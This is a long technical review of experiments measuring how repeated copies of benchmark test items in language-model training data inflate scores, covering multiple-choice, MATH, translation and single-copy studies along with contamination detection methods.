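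Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful curve in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained models from scratch on 83 billion tokens, including randomly chosen book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted each model with the first 500 tokens of an excerpt and compared its next 500 with the original. The overlap score below is about 0.18 for unrelated texts and 1 for a perfect copy. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, according to the model's predictions, so 1 means the model predicts the true text with near-certainty.

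| Exposures | Overlap, 1B model | Overlap, 8B model | Perplexity, 1B model | Perplexity, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

Xu and his coauthors say this confirms the log-linear pattern, but the overlap scores look more like an S-shaped curve. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three doublings from 1 exposure to 8 raise the score by 0.006, and the three from 8 to 64 raise it by 0.70. The next doubling adds only 0.08 because there is little left to gain. The older results may look smoother because each group mixed easy passages, which need few copies, with hard ones that need many.

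von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, controlled for easy text directly. They sorted book excerpts into 12 groups with 1 to 128 exposures and balanced the groups by how predictable a model found the excerpts beforehand. With ordinary training, a 3-billion-parameter model memorized little at low counts, after which extraction grew logarithmically and levelled off. When they instead trained the model to fill in missing middles, cutting each copy at different points, extraction rose roughly in a straight line. So the log-linear rule is a fair description of part of the curve under ordinary training, and a poor guide to the first few copies.

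Recall also begins to rise steeply after fewer exposures in larger models. Xu and his coauthors put the start of substantial recall at about 64 exposures for a model with 1 billion parameters, 32 for 3 billion and 16 for 8 billion. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three, which is a long extrapolation from three points. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) showed no verbatim recall even at 128 exposures, but it doesn't test the prediction because its developers used a training method designed to prevent memorization.

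The effect of size doesn't depend on larger models being better at guessing ordinary language. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random strings of 100 bits, which contain no patterns to guess from, and larger models still needed fewer presentations to memorize them. Models also memorized faster as training went on. After training on one set of strings, the largest single-layer model memorized some strings from a new set (meaning it got 90% of the bits right) after one presentation. These experiments don't establish a safe number of copies for today's much larger models.

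The perplexity columns matter more for benchmarks than the overlap scores. After 8 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model still couldn't recite the excerpts, but its perplexity on them had fallen from 16.1 to 3.4. Recitation is a demanding test because one wrong token can change the rest of the continuation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a model has memorized a passage from a realistic chance of generating it. A passage with a generation probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. A multiple-choice test often requires only that the model assign a higher probability to the right option than to three others, so a few copies could in principle change an answer long before anyone could extract the item.

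### From memory to a test score

Memorization can also leave a score unchanged. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured memorization and its effect on scores separately, using BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in blanks. They trained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled copies of SST-5, a set of film-review sentences rated on a five-point scale from negative to positive. Half of the test sentences were in this training data ("seen") and half were not ("unseen"). They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the rating task with a separate set of labelled sentences that had also been in the mix.

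Their two measures are

mem = accuracy at filling in the labels of seen items − the same for unseen items, before fine-tuning

expl = accuracy on the rating task for seen items − the same for unseen items, after fine-tuning

Mem measures memorization of the labels, and expl measures exploitation, the advantage the model gets from those labels on the test. Because the researchers split the test at random, neither half should be easier, which avoids the main weakness of EPG.

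Both measures grew with the number of copies. At 200 copies, mem reached about 60 percentage points and expl almost 40. However, the contamination was heavy for the size of the corpus. Repeating 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 seen test sentences 200 times each gives 400,000 labelled sentences, alongside only 60 million tokens of Wikipedia. If sentences averaged 20 tokens, SST-5 would have made up more than a tenth of the training text.

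When Magar and Schwartz used 100 copies of the test data and 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, mem was still 15 points but expl was less than 1, so the model had memorized some of the labels but gained almost nothing from them on the test. When the copies appeared only in the first third of training, expl reached 17 points and was higher than mem, so the fill-in-the-blank test did not measure everything the model had retained.

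Memorized text may leave a model's answer unchanged for several reasons. The model might have answered correctly anyway. If it would get 70% of a benchmark right without contamination, perfect memory can add at most 30 points. The copy may not include the answer, as with the reading passages that OpenAI found in GPT-3's corpus. The test prompt may also fail to trigger recall. Carlini and his coauthors could extract 33% of their passages from the 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. A test that puts new instructions before a question or reorders its options gives the model less of the original context.

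Fine-tuning can also lead a model to rely on the content of a question instead of a remembered label. Magar and Schwartz repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, which did not change what the model had memorized beforehand. Two of the three seeds that produced the most exploitation were among the three worst on unseen items.

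## How much scores rise as copies multiply

Magar and Schwartz found that BERT's advantage on the test items it had trained on grew with the number of copies. Later researchers have also inserted test items into the training data a known number of times, but with larger models and other kinds of test. They compare the model's scores on these items with its scores on items they left out, or with the scores of a model that never trained on the items. The results depend heavily on whether the model has to choose an answer or write one.

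### Choosing between options

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, and divided them at random into groups. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data. They inserted each question in the other groups 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, depending on the group, at random positions in a corpus of web text. Each copy had the same wording as the test and included the correct answer.

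The table gives accuracy for Chinchilla-optimal models, which were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget.

| Model size | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
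| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

The paper's description of the method gives the third level as 36 copies, but its table of results gives 32. The correct number is probably 36, since that continues the tripling from 4 to 12. The difference hardly affects the curve.

Dividing the gain by the number of copies gives the average gain per copy. For the 774-million-parameter model:

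| Copies | Gain over no copies (points) | Average gain per copy | Gain per extra copy since the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 32.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 32 or 36 | 43.8 | 1.4 or 1.2 | 0.6 or 0.5 |
| 144 | 46.9 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

By the third level, the model had gained 43.8 of the 50.8 points it could gain over its clean score, so the last hundred or so copies raised accuracy by only 3 points in total.

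The smallest model's gains did not shrink in this way at first. It gained about 1.5 points per copy over the first 4 copies, 1.1 over the next 8, and 1.0 to 1.2 over the next 20 or 24, so its score rose almost linearly until it neared the ceiling. With 4 copies, the largest model gained 16 points and the smallest gained 6. With 144 copies, the largest gained 43 and the smallest gained 54, because all four models reached about 96% and the smallest had started lowest. A weaker model's score can therefore be inflated more than a stronger one's if there are enough copies.

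A handful of copies can raise scores this much because the model only has to rank the right option first, not recite it. The software compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length. Four copies raised the 350-million-parameter model's score by 11 points, although 8 exposures hardly changed recitation in the 1-billion-parameter model that Xu and his coauthors trained.

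One weakness of the design is that a single model trains on every group of questions, so copies of one question might help it answer another. Benchmarks contain many near-duplicates, and *Train Once, Answer All* reports that training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Bordt and his coauthors removed near-duplicates before they started. On the 10,000 holdout questions, a heavily contaminated model then scored 42.2% and a clean one 41.9%, so any spillover was too small to distort the table.

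*Train Once, Answer All* also repeats the main experiment with a newer 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gains were much smaller, about 1 point for 4 copies and 19 points for 144. This model trained on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, and further training on new text weakens the effect of earlier copies. Its score also stayed well below the maximum, so the gain per copy fell only from about 0.25 to 0.13 points. The number of copies at which extra ones stop raising the score is therefore not fixed, because saturation depends on how high the score has already risen.

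### Writing out a solution

On many current benchmarks, the model writes an answer instead of choosing one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied one of these, MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, again on about 20 tokens per parameter, and inserted the whole test set into the training data between 0 and 3,162 times. Unlike Bordt and his coauthors, they trained a separate model for each copy count. This rules out interference between copy counts but takes much more compute, which is why their models are smaller.

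With up to about 10 copies, the models scored almost zero, close to what they would have scored with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. The scoring software at first rejected about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, which would have hidden part of the jump, so the researchers worked with the software's developers to fix it.

The two experiments include nearly matched models, each with about 350 million parameters and trained on roughly 7 billion tokens of educational web pages. Twelve copies raised the multiple-choice score by 25 points, while ten copies of MATH had almost no effect on the MATH score. A shortage of MATH test text can't explain the difference. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so ten copies made up 0.2% of the larger model's training data. In the multiple-choice experiment, 10,000 questions come to only about half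 a million tokens.

The likelier explanation is the length of the answer. The reference solutions in MATH range from 15 to 1,949 tokens, and a model that is reciting one has to get every token right, or at least recover from any slip. These models were too small to do the mathematics, so they had little chance of recovering. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of a slip at each token of a 200-token solution:

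- With a 5% chance of a slip, it finishes 0.95²⁰⁰ = 0.004% of the time.
- With a 1% chance, it finishes 0.99²⁰⁰ = 13% of the time.
- With a 0.1% chance, it finishes 0.999²⁰⁰ = 82% of the time.

Copies can therefore make the model much more accurate at each token without raising the score, until the error rate is low enough for the model to generate whole solutions without a mistake. The score then rises steeply. This also fits the researchers' finding that the models' loss on the solutions fell at copy counts too low to raise the score.

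Schaeffer and colleagues put this in a more general form. They found that the average loss on the t-th token of a solution is roughly

Lₜ = E + A × t^(−α)

where E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so adding up the losses gives the probability of producing a whole solution of T tokens:

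P(T) = exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T))

The second term in the loss shrinks as the solution goes on, because the model has more of the memorized text to continue from, but E stays the same throughout. If E is 0.05, it alone cuts the probability of finishing a 200-token solution to e^(−10), or about 0.005%. With enough copies, E falls almost to zero. If α is also above 1, the total loss stays bounded however long the solution is, so the model can finish even very long solutions with a reasonable probability.

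If one slip can ruin a memorized solution, then more randomness in a model's choices should hurt contaminated models most, especially on long solutions. The researchers tested this by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. The main results used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with 10 or fewer copies but cut those of highly contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The largest model with 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

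The highest copy counts are much higher than a real corpus is likely to contain. Each model had a fixed number of training tokens, so inserted copies displaced ordinary text. A hundred copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data but about 20% of the smallest model's, and 3,162 copies made up more than 60% even for the largest. The jump near 100 copies is good evidence for a threshold, but the threshold may be at a different count for larger models or longer training.

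### Reworded problems

The models had learned the text of the MATH problems but no usable mathematics, so their gains disappeared when the researchers altered the problems. The researchers changed only the wording in one version and only the numbers in another. No model solved more than 0.04% of either version (2 of 5,000 problems), whether or not it had trained on the test.

Rewording a benchmark does not always remove the effect of contamination. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 31 billion parameters on invented programming tasks. Each task had four possible values, and nothing in the task indicated which was correct, so a model without the leaked answer could only guess. Singh trained on two versions of each leaked answer, repeating each version 32 times. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded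 ones. The models were much larger than Schaeffer's and only had to remember which value went with which task, which is easier to carry over to new wording than a long solution. Singh used a single repetition count, so the results don't show how the gain grows with the number of copies.

Rewording can also make questions harder, and without a clean model for comparison, the resulting drop in score looks like contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that on HellaSwag, clean models scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions. After a correction for this, the gap was close to zero for models fine-tuned only on the benchmarks' legitimate training questions and about 19 points for models fine-tuned on the test. Models with lower doses of test text fell in between. Schaeffer's result doesn't have this problem, because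 the clean models scored almost zero to begin with and harder questions could barely lower their scores.

### Translating a sentence

A translation test item has two parts, the source sentence and a reference translation, and a web page may contain only one of them. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested which part of a copy matters. They removed test items that overlapped with the training data, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. In separate runs that continued from partly trained versions of these models, they inserted the remaining items into the training data 1, 10 or 100 times, either as complete pairs in the test's format or as one side alone.

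They measured translation quality mainly with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its short word sequences overlap with those in the reference. The averages below come from their published scores for 13 language pairs, with the copies inserted about 90% of the way through training.

| Copies | 1B model, full pairs | 8B model, full pairs | 8B model, source only | 8B model, translation only |
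|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 23.0 |
| 100 | 20.5 | 37.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |

With full pairs, the larger model's score rose by about 6 points from 1 copy to 10 and by between 6 and 7 from 10 to 100. This is close to the log-linear pattern that Carlini and his coauthors found for memorization, so the gain per copy falls quickly, from an average of 0.8 points over the first ten copies to 0.07 over the next 90.

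A hundred copies of the source sentence alone did not raise the score, and a hundred copies of the translation alone raised it by only about 1 point. The model may well have memorized the translation, but no training example connected it to the source sentence in the test. Because 100 copies of either half can raise the score less than 10 copies of the full pair, a single total that mixes partial and full copies would be misleading.

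Some of the gain from full pairs could be a real improvement in translation, since the test items are also good training examples. To check, the researchers also tested the models on the following year's test, which they had not inserted. For the five language pairs with published scores on both tests, going from 10 copies to 100 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's gain on the inserted test from 7.7 points to 13.8, but its gain on the other test rose only from 2.6 to 2.9. Beyond 10 copies, repetition mostly helped the model with the particular sentences it had trained on.

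Because resources were limited, the experiments used only one random starting point and one ordering of the data. Scores for individual language pairs also varied between checkpoints, and a BLEU point doesn't represent the same difference in quality at every level. The overall rise is much larger than the noise, but small differences between language pairs may not mean anything.

### A fall after ten copies

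The main evidence that more copies can lower a score comes from Jiang and colleagues, who inserted test sets up to 20 times into the training data of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Scores on SQuAD, MMLU and SST-2 (a two-class version of the film-review test that Magar and Schwartz used) rose, then declined after about 10 copies. With 20 copies, some scores were lower than with none. Jiang and colleagues call this pattern U-shaped, although it is an inverted U.

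Model size doesn't explain the difference from later results. Bordt's smallest model had the same number of parameters and a similar ratio of tokens to parameters, and it improved at every level up to 144 copies.

A better explanation for two of the three benchmarks is that the tests barely measured what the models had memorized. The clean model scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 48.3% on SST-2, where guessing gives 50%. Its SST-2 score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between training runs. The wording of the prompt mattered even more. After one insertion of the SST-2 test with its answers, accuracy ranged from 46% to 57% across ten prompts. A decline of a few points on such a test could easily be noise.

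The larger GPT-2 that Jiang and his coauthors trained, with 774 million parameters, scored 23.9% on MMLU after seeing 60 copies of it, against 22.9% with none. Bordt's model of the same size reached 93.0% on its mixed test with 32 or 36 copies. MMLU questions made up 21.8% of that test, so even if the model got every other question right, it must have answered at least 68% of the MMLU questions correctly. Both models had a Chinchilla-style training budget. The most likely cause of the gap is the format of the test. Bordt and his coauthors compared the probabilities of the full answers, while Jiang and his coauthors appear to have scored the letters A to D, which small models often handle badly.

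Too much repetition might also have made the models worse in general. Schaeffer and his coauthors cite a 2022 experiment by Hernandez and others in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly harmed performance on other text. Jiang's summarization results fit this idea. As the number of copies increased, the summaries shared more words with the reference summaries, but an automatic measure of their overall quality rose and then fell. The models may have been remembering more of the test while getting worse at writing. Performance on SQuAD, where the model writes a short answer based on a passage, could have suffered in the same way.

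This kind of damage is plausible, but scores don't always stop rising after ten copies. In Schaeffer's experiment, models still recited the test solutions when the test made up much of their training data, although they were almost certainly poor at anything else. Kocyigit and his coauthors mention that scores for some language pairs peaked and then declined. But when full source-target pairs were inserted late in training, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on all 13 language pairs from 1 copy to 10 and again from 10 to 100. Jiang and his coauthors also found an exception to their own pattern on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic. The lowest score there came at 3 repetitions, which looks more like noise than a trend.

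### Steady gains and thresholds

Except in Jiang's results, scores rise with the number of copies, but each extra copy eventually adds less. The multiple-choice and MATH scores reached a ceiling. The translation scores were still rising at 100 copies, though by then each extra copy added much less than the early ones had.

Tests differ much more in the early part of the curve. Multiple-choice scores rose noticeably with 4 copies and translation scores with 10, while MATH scores hardly rose until there were nearly 100. An average of eight copies per item, roughly what K2-Horizon's developers found for MMLU, could therefore inflate scores greatly on one test and not at all on another.

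Part of the difference probably comes from how close the model is to the right answer before it trains on any copies. A question is usually marked either right or wrong, so each one has some number of copies at which the model starts to get it right. On a multiple-choice test, the model is already close on many questions and needs only a few copies to get them right, while others take dozens, so the average score rises steadily. Schaeffer's models were nowhere near solving any of the MATH problems and had to memorize almost the whole solution, so a few copies were enough for few of the problems. A model that can already solve half of MATH would be close on some of the others, and a few copies might be enough to supply the one step it gets wrong. Scores could then rise gradually, starting well before the threshold near 100 copies. Schaeffer and his coauthors could not test this with models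 of at most 344 million parameters, and they caution that genuine reasoning ability may interact with contamination in ways their experiments could not capture.

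## Whether a single copy raises a score

A presence label changes when an item goes from no copies to one, but most of the experiments described so far did not test a single copy. Bordt and his coauthors, for instance, tabulated no multiple-choice scores between zero copies and four. In the translation experiment, which did test a single copy, one complete pair raised the larger model's score by about 2 BLEU points and the smaller model's by about 1. Researchers who have studied single copies on other tests disagree about whether one copy matters, partly because some measured accuracy and others measured loss or the model's memory for the order of the questions.

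### Ignoring rare matches

Singh and colleagues expected a model to gain less from text that occurs once in a very large corpus than from text that occurs many times. To test this, they calculated a PaLM-style share of matching n-grams for each item, then recalculated it counting only n-grams that occur at least 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the corpus. The analysis covered 13 benchmarks, four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models.

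The 50-word item from earlier has 43 overlapping 8-grams. Suppose 30 of them occur three times in the corpus, ten occur 12 times, and three never occur:

- With a minimum count of 1, 40 of the 43 match, so the item scores 93%.
- With a minimum count of 5 or 10, ten match, so it scores 23%.
- With a minimum count of 20 or 100, none match, so it scores 0%.

At a threshold of 70%, the item is contaminated if the minimum count is 1 and clean if it is higher. If the model does unusually well on items like this one, moving them into the clean subset raises that subset's accuracy and lowers the EPG. Singh and colleagues found that higher minimum counts either lowered the EPG or made no difference, and they concluded that even one occurrence matters.

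The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of a single occurrence, because the next minimum count tested above 1 was 5. A minimum of 5 excluded n-grams that occurred one to four times, and the gain could have come mainly from those that occurred three or four times.

Nor does the result mean that the number of copies is irrelevant, though it is easy to read it that way. A minimum count drops rare matches completely, when the right treatment might be to give them less weight. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 equally hard items:

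| Copies in the corpus | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 60% |
| 1 to 4 | 100 | 65% |
| 5 or more | 100 | 80% |

The model gets 625 items right, or 62.5%. With a minimum count of 1, the clean subset is the 800 items with no copies, and the EPG is 62.5 − 60 = 2.5 points. With a minimum count of 5, the clean subset also includes the 100 items with one to four copies. Accuracy on this subset is 545 out of 900, or 60.6%, and the EPG falls to 1.9 points. Raising the minimum count makes the estimate worse, even though the items with many copies gained four times as much as the items with few.

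The EPG falls whenever the dropped items do even slightly better than the items with no copies. So the experiment can show whether rare matches come with any gain, but not whether that gain is as large as for common ones.

It is also unclear how many of the rare matches were copies of benchmark items, since eight consecutive tokens can easily come from an unrelated page. Singh and colleagues illustrate the effect with the largest Llama 1 model on PIQA, where the model picks the more probable of two answers. They suggest that on such tests, any training text that contains part of the right answer may make that answer more probable, even if the text is unrelated to the question. Consistent with this, matches inside the answer predicted the model's gains on PIQA and HellaSwag better than matches anywhere in the item. A phrase that occurs once might therefore help the model without having been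 copied from the benchmark. OpenAI suspected that the PIQA items it flagged were simply easier, and an analysis done after training can't rule that out here either.

The experiment shows little about mathematics. Even with a minimum count of 1, the n-gram metric showed no significant gain on six of the 13 benchmarks, including MATH and GSM8K, so there was no gain for a higher minimum count to remove. Singh and colleagues found gains on both with another metric, which uses only the longest run of tokens that an item shares with the corpus. But a minimum count is hard to define for that metric. If a run of 16 tokens occurs once and its first eight tokens occur ten times, the count could be one or ten. Singh and colleagues left this problem for later work.

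### Random assignment in the Hubble models

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which items get one copy. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, assigning each test item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for small tests. Each copy was a separate document in the test's format with the right answer filled in, and the software never split one across two training sequences. For comparison, they trained standard models on the same corpus without the insertions.

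They also left out any short test item that already occurred word for word in the corpus, so that items given one copy had only one. They aimed for more than 1,000 items with no copies and more than 1,000 with one, because a small effect is hard to detect in a small group.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on PopQA (a set of short factual questions), HellaSwag and PIQA. This is the best evidence that a single copy can raise a score. Items were assigned at random, so those with one copy should be no easier than the rest, and each copy was a whole item rather than a stray phrase. The text does not give the size of the increases. With groups this size, a difference of a point or two on one benchmark could be due to chance, but increases on three benchmarks are less likely to be.

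PopQA is the most informative of the three because the model has to write the answer. Ten copies hardly helped models write out MATH solutions, but a PopQA answer is usually a name or a short phrase. The length of the answer seems to matter more than whether the model writes or chooses it.

Wei and colleagues do not report a one-copy gain on their other two standard tests, MMLU and WinoGrande. The 8-billion-parameter standard model scored only 28% on MMLU, little better than guessing. WinoGrande asks which of two words belongs in a sentence, and each sentence has a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. Wei and colleagues inserted only one of each pair. The models did worse on the omitted twins than on unrelated unseen items, which suggests that they had learned to associate an answer with the wording and repeated it when a small change made it wrong.

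The format of the copy also mattered. When the researchers inserted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and then tested the model in a fill-in-the-blank format, accuracy fell as the number of copies increased. A single copy in a different format from the test might therefore leave the score unchanged or even lower it.

Copies of one item can also affect the score on another. Wei and colleagues included ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with missing words, in which many items begin with the same sentence. Because copies were assigned at random, some of these related items had none and others had many. The standard models scored almost zero on ELLie, but the contaminated models correctly answered more than half of the items that had no copies. Most of the gain on an item with one copy could likewise come from a related item with 256 copies, so Wei and colleagues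 ruled out using ELLie to compare the effects of different numbers of copies.

Spillover was much smaller elsewhere. Items with no copies improved slightly on PopQA and under some ways of scoring HellaSwag, but not on the other tests. The fairest way to estimate the effect of one copy is still to compare items with one copy to items with none in the same model, because a comparison with the standard model would include the spillover.

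### Lower loss, same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues found what looks like a much bigger effect of one copy when they measured loss. For each number of copies of the MATH test set, they fitted a curve to the losses of their five sizes of model:

L(C) = F + K × C^(−β)

where L is the average loss per token on the test, C is the amount of computation used in training, and F, K and β are constants chosen to fit the data. F is the floor, which the loss approaches as computation increases without limit. For models trained on clean data, F was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with even one copy had a loss below this. If the curve is right, no amount of extra training on clean data could do as much for the loss as adding one copy of the test.

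Five models are weak evidence for that conclusion. The curve has three constants, and it predicts a floor for the loss at infinite computation, although the largest model used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. The predicted floor of 3.594 is equivalent to a perplexity of about 36, which is poor for text as formulaic as worked mathematics, so the true floor is probably lower.

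A more modest finding, that one copy of the test set reduced loss, doesn't depend on the extrapolation. The fitted curve for clean models is above the floor at every size, so a model with a loss below the floor also did better than a clean model of the same size would have. The single copy was only about 0.02% of the largest model's training data.

Some of the reduction may have come from learning what MATH solutions look like rather than from remembering particular ones. The test set's 5,000 problems and solutions share the same notation and style, so training on 4,999 of the solutions could help a model predict the remaining one. The same paper has some evidence for this. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned clean models on MATH's separate training problems, the models' loss on the test problems also fell. Leaving a random half of the test problems out of the training data, as Wei and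 colleagues did with some of their items, would have separated the two effects.

The lower loss didn't lead to more right answers, because the model still had almost no chance of reproducing a whole solution. Suppose one copy reduces the average loss on a 200-token solution from 3.6 to 3.3 per token. The model becomes about 10²⁶ times as likely to produce the solution, but the probability only rises from about 10^(−313) to 10^(−287).

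On a multiple-choice test, reducing the loss on the right option by 0.3 could be enough to change the model's answer. If the right option has a loss of 2.2 and the best wrong option has a loss of 2.0, the model picks the wrong one. If a copy lowers the loss on the right option to 1.9, the model picks the right one instead. Only answers to questions this close change, so the average gain from one copy would be small even if the copy made every right answer more probable.

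Huang, Yang and Potts found that a model can recite very little of a passage after one exposure. This is compatible with the result from Schaeffer and colleagues, though they think the two may conflict. Perplexity can fall well before recitation begins, as it also did in the models that Xu and his coauthors trained.

### Experiments that found little or nothing

The MATH scores are one reason to think a single copy hardly matters. Another is that Bordt and his coauthors found differences of one or two percentage points for a single copy, within their margins of error, and inferred that the effect was at most about three points.

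This limits how large the effect could be but doesn't show that there is none. In their main experiment, the first four copies raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 to 3.9 points per copy, depending on model size. The first copy may have added less than that average, but an effect of one or two points would be consistent with those results.

Effects of this size are very hard to measure. The table shows roughly how many items are needed in each group, one with a single copy and one with none, for an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the 5% significance level. It assumes the model gets about half of the items right.

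| True effect of one copy | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 400 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test items, so an experiment that split them into two groups would probably miss an effect of 5 points. Comparing a contaminated model with a clean one on the same items requires fewer items, because their difficulty is the same for both models. However, scores also vary between training runs, and most of the experiments have only one run per setting.

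*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for contamination differently, using the order in which a benchmark's items appear in its published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders.

1. Split the benchmark into about 50 blocks of consecutive items.
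2. For each block, calculate the probability the model gives to the text in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items in the block about 50 times and calculate the average log-probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Test whether the published order is more probable than the shuffled ones across all the blocks.

They tested this method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets of 500 to about 1,500 items. The three test sets that appeared once had p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, all above the usual 0.05 cutoff for detection. Those that appeared ten or more times all had p-values below 10^(−10). In a second experiment, with test sets that appeared one, two, four or seven times, the method detected some at two copies, but the threshold for detection was around four.

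That threshold does not apply to score inflation. The method detects contamination only if the model has learned something about the order of the questions. To answer a test question, the model only needs to connect it with its answer, and one copy might be enough for that without creating a measurable preference for the published order. The method would also miss items that entered the corpus separately, in forum posts for example, because those copies don't preserve the order.

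Oren and colleagues applied the method to public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found little sign of contamination. They inferred only that the models were unlikely to have trained on most of the test sets more than two to ten times, which would be consistent with a single copy. They cite Magar and Schwartz as evidence that a single copy barely affects scores, but that experiment used BERT, which was fine-tuned before the test.

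### A small average gain

Most of these results are compatible with each other if one copy slightly raises the chance of a right answer on short-answer tests. If it raises the chance from 50% to 52%, nobody could detect the effect from a single item, because the model would have got it right half the time anyway. Even on the Hubble models, loss-based attacks do little better than guessing at telling items with one copy from items with none.

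Many items with one copy each can inflate a benchmark score more than a few items with hundreds of copies. Suppose each of 1,000 items has one copy, which raises the chance of a right answer by 2 percentage points. The model will get 20 more items right on average, adding 2 points to its score. Now suppose only 20 items have copies, but each has hundreds, enough to raise the model's accuracy on them from 50% to 100%. The model will get ten more items right, adding 1 point.

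The 2% is an illustration, and the real figure will vary by test and model. It was effectively zero for small models writing out MATH solutions. For short-answer questions, the Hubble results suggest it can be above zero, and the estimate from Bordt et al. suggests it is at most a few points. Neither result supports ignoring an item with one copy or treating it as if it had 200.

In the experiments with inserted text, models trained on each copy only once. A single copy on a web page that Olmo 3's developers repeated seven times might therefore have an effect closer to four or more inserted copies than to one.

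## Why the same number of copies can have different effects

Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens. With four copies of each test question in the training data, a model with 124 million parameters gained 5 percentage points, while one with 1.6 billion parameters gained 20. The gain therefore can't be predicted from the number of copies alone, because it also depends on model size and other factors.

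### Model size

The same number of copies can affect a larger model more. Kocyigit and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter translation model on the same 325 billion tokens. On average, complete copies inflated the larger model's scores 2.5 times as much as the smaller model's. The largest gains were about 30 BLEU points for the larger model and 9 for the smaller one. Wei and colleagues also detected memorization at lower copy counts in their 8-billion-parameter model than in their 1-billion-parameter model.

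These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of model size. A corpus of 325 billion tokens is about 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only twice the optimal amount for one with 8 billion. The smaller model therefore has much more other text to learn for its size, as well as less capacity to store test items.

A larger model doesn't always gain more. Singh used 32 repetitions in fine-tuning throughout, but the gains varied by both model and task:

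| Model | Database tasks | Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 3.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 10.7 points | 4.3 points |

Singh used a different sampling temperature for Gemma on the database tasks and a different fine-tuning strength in each of the four cases, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that the effect of the same number of repetitions can differ by a factor of three.

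The effect of copies also depends on what the model already knows. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted test items in three languages that were almost absent from their training data (Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba) and found no measurable effect. Among languages with enough training text, contamination raised scores most where the uncontaminated model translated worst. A model apparently needs some knowledge of a language to benefit from a copied translation, but it has less to gain if it already translates well.

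### The amount of other training data

Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on about 5 billion tokens, twice the Chinchilla-optimal number, and found that twelve copies raised its accuracy by 18 points. When they trained a model of the same size on about 37 billion tokens, 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal number, twelve copies produced no measurable gain. In both cases, they spread the copies at random through training.

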